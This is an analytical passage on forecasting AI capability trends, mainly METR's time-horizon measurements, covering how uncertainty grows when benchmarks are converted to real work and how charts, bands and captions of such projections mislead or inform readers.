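Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 40. The increases grow on the original scale, are equal on a log scale, and shrink on a scale that takes the logarithm twice. All three scales rank the models identically. If only the ranking is meaningful, the scores can't show whether progress is speeding up.

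This objection applies less to time horizons, because hours are real units and a forecast that AI will complete 100-hour tasks in METR's suite is testable. But it still applies to predictions about the effects of a 100-hour horizon. A small improvement might have enormous consequences if it lets AI make its first scientific breakthroughs, and even a large one might have few if AI still lacks another skill it needs. The objection also applies to Naam's ratios, since an agent with a horizon 33 times shorter isn't 33 times less useful.

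Forecasters therefore have to guess what value of the measure corresponds to a given effect, as Kokotajlo did when he chose the time horizon an automated coder would need. A more accurate extrapolation of the trend would not have helped him choose it.

### Allowing for the conversion

A forecaster who still wants to use a benchmark can include the conversion as a separate source of error. Let *B* be the benchmark horizon and *W* the horizon at work, both measured in doublings, which means taking logarithms to base 2:

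$$\log_2 W_t = \log_2 B_t - g - s\,t$$

The present gap is *g*, and *s* is how many doublings the gap widens by each year. If the errors are independent, the variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\log_2 W_t) = \text{Var}(\log_2 B_t) + \text{Var}(g) + t^2\,\text{Var}(s)$$

A two-year forecast might have standard deviations of 1 doubling for the benchmark, 0.8 doublings for the present gap between benchmark and work performance, and 1 doubling a year for the gap's growth. Over two years, the variances are 1, 0.64 and 4. A 95% range for the benchmark alone extends by a factor of about 4 in either direction, but the range for work extends by a factor of about 25. These inputs are illustrative, but if the real values are similar, tracking a company's own agents on a fixed set of tasks would improve the forecast much more than further refining METR's trend.

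The alternative is to project something that matters directly, such as how much AI increases productivity. METR has suggested tracking this, and it piloted a method in November. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

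Repeating this test with each new model would produce a trend in working time saved, with no need to convert from a benchmark. The trend would cover only one task, however, and AI may be unusually helpful on that task because a program can easily check how fast a script runs.

Simpler workplace statistics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but this figure doesn't measure how much work they completed. Researchers were also running more experiments, partly because they had more computing power. OpenAI expects that as AI takes over more of the work, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and limit overall progress. For example, if AI makes half of a researcher's work 1.8 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job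 gets done only about 1.3 times as fast.

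## Showing observations, fitted lines and uncertainty bands in charts

A forecaster may allow for every error in a projection, including the gap between benchmarks and real work, but most readers see only the chart. METR warns readers that its newest time-horizon measurements are unreliable, while others have charted the data with a line extending five years ahead and no error band. Experiments on readers have found problems with most common chart designs, so the caption matters a great deal.

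### Where published charts stop

The original chart by Kwa and colleagues shows a fitted line inside a shaded 95% region. The region comes from their bootstrap, so it is a confidence band for the trend, and new models could often land outside it even if the trend continued. Kwa and colleagues justified extending the line by arguing that even if measurement error made every horizon wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still reach days-long or weeks-long tasks within a decade.

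METR then kept the chart up to date on a web page and added more caveats about its right-hand edge. Besides warning about horizons above 16 hours, METR lists recent models that it hasn't measured, which in August 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR asks readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR skips some releases and each evaluation takes at least a week or two. A gap at the right-hand edge can therefore reflect a backlog of evaluations rather than a slowdown in AI progress.

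METR also explains why it doesn't chart a 99% horizon, which many employers would find more useful than a 50% one. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Even the points on METR's time-horizon chart are estimates. People have compared the chart to Moore's law and to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that those show direct measurements of physical quantities, whereas a time horizon comes from a statistical model. They recommend reading the chart alongside two others. One plots how hard each task is for AI against the time it takes people, and the other plots each AI's chance of success at tasks of various lengths. On the second, going from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one looks like a small improvement, which is right if tasks in that range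 are about equally hard for AI.

Other versions of METR's chart often omit some of these warnings. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg plots the record horizon among 26 models and prints the date of the latest observation, April 2026, so readers can see where the data end. Poleg also notes that the benchmark doesn't cover every real-world job. But the accompanying text says the chart shows work that AI can complete "reliably", even though an AI fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

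Plotting only the record can also create a false plateau. Suppose three successive models have true horizons of 10, 12 and 14 hours, but METR overestimates the first at 15 hours and measures the others correctly. The record then stays at 15 hours while the true horizon rises by 40%.

### One number for each date

The web page *AI Doubling Rate* continues METR's trend in a table. It starts from 5 hours in November 2025, doubles the horizon every seven months and reaches 1,280 hours, or eight months of work, in July 2030. Each date has a single value with no range.

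The table below repeats the calculation with other doubling times: the two ends of Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval, METR's January fit to models since 2023, and METR's November estimate.

| Doubling time | January 2027 | July 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 17 hours | 4 months of work |
| 7 months | 20 hours | 8 months of work |
| 166 days | 30 hours | 3 years of work |
| 131 days | 48 hours | 21 years of work |
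| 110 days | 73 hours | 115 years of work |

The slowest and fastest rates give projections that differ by a factor of about four for January 2027 and more than 300 for July 2030. But the original table gives readers no reason to trust its last row less than its second.

The page predicted a 40-hour horizon for August 2027. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that level on METR's newer tasks in November 2026.

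Critics of extrapolation can be too precise as well. Naam gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours, converted from ECI scores, but three significant figures are hard to justify in a range where METR didn't trust its own direct measurements.

These problems also affect well-known charts. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that people often misinterpreted METR's original plot because its measures are complex. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

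### A projection to 2030 from ten models

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth. They extend METR's trend to the end of 2030 in one chart and conclude from it that by 2030, AI will have roughly 5,000 times the capability of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5.

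These multiples refer to the 80% time horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 83 hours. The chart therefore projects that AI will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person about two working weeks. Readers can picture such tasks and check the projection later. "5,000 times more capable" is much harder to interpret because capability has no natural unit.

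Dividing every result by GPT-4's result also makes the scale depend on one old measurement. METR's January revision cut GPT-4's 50% horizon by about a third. If its 80% horizon fell by the same proportion, every other model's score on this scale would rise by half, even if that model's own horizon stayed the same.

The chart plots all 32 models in METR's data at the time, but the line is fitted only to the ten with "gpt" in their names. Readers can learn this only from the supplement. The filter drops GPT-3, o1, o3 and o4-mini, which are also OpenAI models. Five of the ten fitted models are versions of GPT-4 released within 14 months of one another, so they provide little evidence about growth over several years.

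GPT-2 has a very large effect on the result because it is the only one of the ten models from before 2022. A point's influence on a fitted slope grows with its distance from the average date, and GPT-2 accounts for about 60% of the total squared distance, Σ(*x* − *x̄*)². If its horizon were half as long, the line would be steeper and the projection for the end of 2030 would be about 1.8 times as high. A twofold error is quite possible, since GPT-2's 80% horizon is a fraction of a second and METR's shortest tasks take about one second.

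The choice of models probably had little effect on the slope, though. A fit to the ten models gives a doubling time of about seven months, while a fit to all 32 gives 6.8 months, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 7.8.

The caption describes no uncertainty band for the projection, which is a bigger problem. Even if slope error is the only error after the last observation, the interval for all 32 models implies a range of about 2,200 to 11,500 times GPT-4 by the end of 2030. The random-walk formula, with six yearly changes and shocks typical of computer hardware, gives a factor of about 10 either way after five years, which would widen the range to roughly 500 to 50,000 times GPT-4.

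Progress is already ahead of the line. If the line reaches 5,000 times GPT-4's time horizon at the end of 2030 and doubles every seven months, its value in April 2026 is about 20 minutes. METR's record 80% horizon passed three hours that month, nine times as long. If the 5,000 figure refers to the start of 2030 instead, the line is still too low by a factor of nearly three.

A chart beside the projection compares the doubling times of 12 AI measures with Moore's law and, unlike the projection, has 95% error bars. But O'Neill and colleagues selected the measures partly for how well they fit an exponential. They started with 298 and kept 158, requiring among other things that an exponential explain at least half of the variation, then picked 12 they considered representative. So the chart can't show how common exponential growth is in AI, only how fast these measures grew.

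A careful reader can still learn from the projection that the task length AI could handle doubled about every seven months up to November 2025, and see where another five years at that rate would lead. The projection doesn't show how likely that outcome is. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, and their economic argument depends only on rapid progress, so a wrong multiple wouldn't refute it. But the multiple is the part other people are most likely to repeat.

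### How readers extend exponential growth

Readers extrapolate even when a chart leaves out the line. To test how well people do this, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975) gave participants a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the growth gives about 20,000. Typically, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of that.

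Adding the last yearly increase of 93 five more times gives 613, about 3% of the right answer. Graphs didn't solve the problem, and people with everyday experience of growing quantities did no better.

If people judge time horizons in the same way, many who see an ordinary chart of METR's data without a trend line will make forecasts that are far too low. At METR's latest pace, a tenfold underestimate equals about a year of progress. However, the participants were extending clean, made-up numbers, and AI progress could slow down, so a low guess about AI isn't necessarily a mistake as it was in the experiment.

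A logarithmic axis lets readers extend an exponential trend by continuing a straight line, but many people can't read one. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano and colleagues randomly showed Americans the same data on coronavirus deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked which of two weeks had more deaths. About 84% of the people with the linear chart answered correctly, compared with 41% of those with the logarithmic one.

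The effect on forecasts was smaller. On average, the linear group predicted about 63,000 deaths a week ahead and the logarithmic group about 71,000. Both forecasts were higher than the 56,000 or so from the researchers' statistical model, perhaps because deaths in the United States were no longer growing exponentially.

The question about two weeks favoured the linear chart because it concerned a difference in absolute numbers, which a linear axis shows as height. A logarithmic chart would be better for showing whether the doubling time had changed. That is usually the important question for AI capability trends, so a log axis is still the better choice. The designer can make it easier to read by labelling it in familiar units, such as one minute, one hour, one working day and one working week. A note explaining that each equal step upwards multiplies the value by the same factor would also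 help.

### Bands, cones and sample paths

Weather forecasters have more experience than AI forecasters in showing uncertainty to the public. The US National Hurricane Center has long drawn a widening cone around a storm's expected path, traditionally sized so that the storm's centre would stay inside it about two-thirds of the time.

Many people misread this cone. Lace Padilla and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, asked people to judge hurricanes from either a cone or a set of possible tracks. People who saw the cone tended to think its growing width meant the storm was getting bigger. People who saw separate tracks understood the distribution better, but when judging the risk at one place, they gave too much weight to a track that happened to pass through it.

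A band around an AI trend also widens with time, because the forecaster knows less about later dates. Readers could make a similar mistake and think the band shows that AI systems will become more varied. This is only an analogy, and nobody seems to have tested whether readers of AI charts misread them this way, but a sentence in the caption would be an easy way to prevent the confusion.

Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar (2015) tested an animated alternative to error bars in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences about Reliability of Variable Ordering*. Each frame showed one possible outcome, drawn at random from the distribution, so people could estimate how often one quantity would exceed another by watching how often it did. They were much more accurate with the animations than with error bars when comparing two or three quantities.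 For most questions about a single quantity, the animation made little difference.

In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (2018), Alex Kale and colleagues studied a task that more closely resembles reading an AI trend. They showed people a short series of data and asked which of two underlying trends had produced it. People could identify the right trend from weaker evidence with animated outcomes than with static displays.

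The researchers in that experiment knew both trends and had generated the data from one of them, but an AI forecaster doesn't know the possible trends in advance. An animation whose sample paths all come from one exponential model will show that model's uncertainty very clearly but leave out the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Choosing what to draw

Points without a fitted line are the best choice for a chart that only records past results. Each point should have its own interval, because otherwise the newest looks as certain as the oldest. METR says its choice of tasks often leaves its estimates uncertain by a factor of 2 in both directions, but the interval Cotra gave for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider. A chart meant to inform a decision about 2028 should include a forecast, because readers would otherwise have to make their own, which would probably be worse.

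A single extended line is easy to read and to check later. It is acceptable for a short extension if the chart marks where the data end, for example by changing from a solid line to a dashed one. Over five years, a single line hides most of the uncertainty, as the table of doubling times shows.

An uncertainty band adds information to a fitted line only if readers know what the band represents. If someone extends the original 207-day trend two years beyond the last observation, Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time gives a band from a factor of 1.4 below the line to a factor of 1.8 above it. The random-walk formula, with the same six yearly changes and hardware-sized shocks as before, gives a factor of 3.5 in either direction. A designer could label both bands "95%", but only the second is meant to contain future results.

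Scenarios can show disagreements that don't fit into one band. Another chart by O'Neill and colleagues has five scenarios for world economic output per person up to 2050, ranging from an intelligence explosion, in which output grows by 30% a year from 2028, to human extinction in 2031. The chart clearly shows how much economists and AI researchers disagree, but it has no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether extinction is meant to be as likely as modest growth.

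The choice of scenarios can also mislead. At the paper's growth rates, the modest-growth and widespread-adoption scenarios end up within about 4% of each other in 2050, while the intelligence explosion scenario multiplies today's output nearly 500-fold. Someone who treats the five lines as equally likely would give two-fifths of the probability to almost the same outcome.

Sample paths can combine the advantages of bands and scenarios if the forecaster gives each scenario a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to the recent pace, 40% to the slower long-run pace and 10% to a plateau. A chart with 20 paths would then show ten at the recent pace, eight at the long-run pace and two that plateau, with random shocks added to each path. Readers could count the paths to see how likely each scenario is, and the forecaster couldn't include a plateau without giving its probability. The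 paths should be faint enough that no single one looks like the prediction.

Most published charts probably need only points with intervals, two labelled lines for the two plausible growth rates, and a band around one of them. Two years is a reasonable limit for extending the lines past the data unless the forecaster has a causal model that supports a longer extension.

### A worked caption

The example below applies this design to METR's January 2026 data. The last point is Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. The horizon would reach 70 hours two years later at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about 250 hours at the 131-day doubling time seen since 2023. By then, the random-walk band around the slower line spans 20 to 250 hours, so the faster line ends at the band's upper edge.

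These numbers assume yearly shocks of 0.3 on a natural log scale, which is typical of computer hardware and may be too small for AI. One year into the projection, the band runs from 8 to 45 hours. METR's later figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is inside the band and much closer to the faster line's 37 hours than to the slower line's 19, although the tasks had changed by then.

A caption for this chart could read:

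> **Length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, 2019–2025, with projections to November 2027.** Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and each equal step up the axis multiplies it by the same amount. Dots are models that set a record on release. Vertical bars are METR's 95% intervals, which reflect the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts, but not errors in the human times. The data end at the vertical line, in November 2025. Both projections start from the last dot and assume exponential growth. The solid line continues the average pace since 2019 (doubling every 196 days) and reaches 70 hours. The dashed line continues the pace since 2023 (doubling every 131 days) and reaches about 250 hours. We have not estimated which is more likely. The shaded prediction band around the solid line has a 95% chance of containing the record on any one date if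 growth keeps its long-run average pace, with lasting yearly shocks of about 35% up or down. The band widens because we know less about later dates. It leaves out measurement error in the last dot, any lasting change in the pace of progress and the possibility of a plateau. No task in the test takes longer than 30 hours, so checking higher values will require new tasks. The chart does not show how well AI performs in ordinary jobs.
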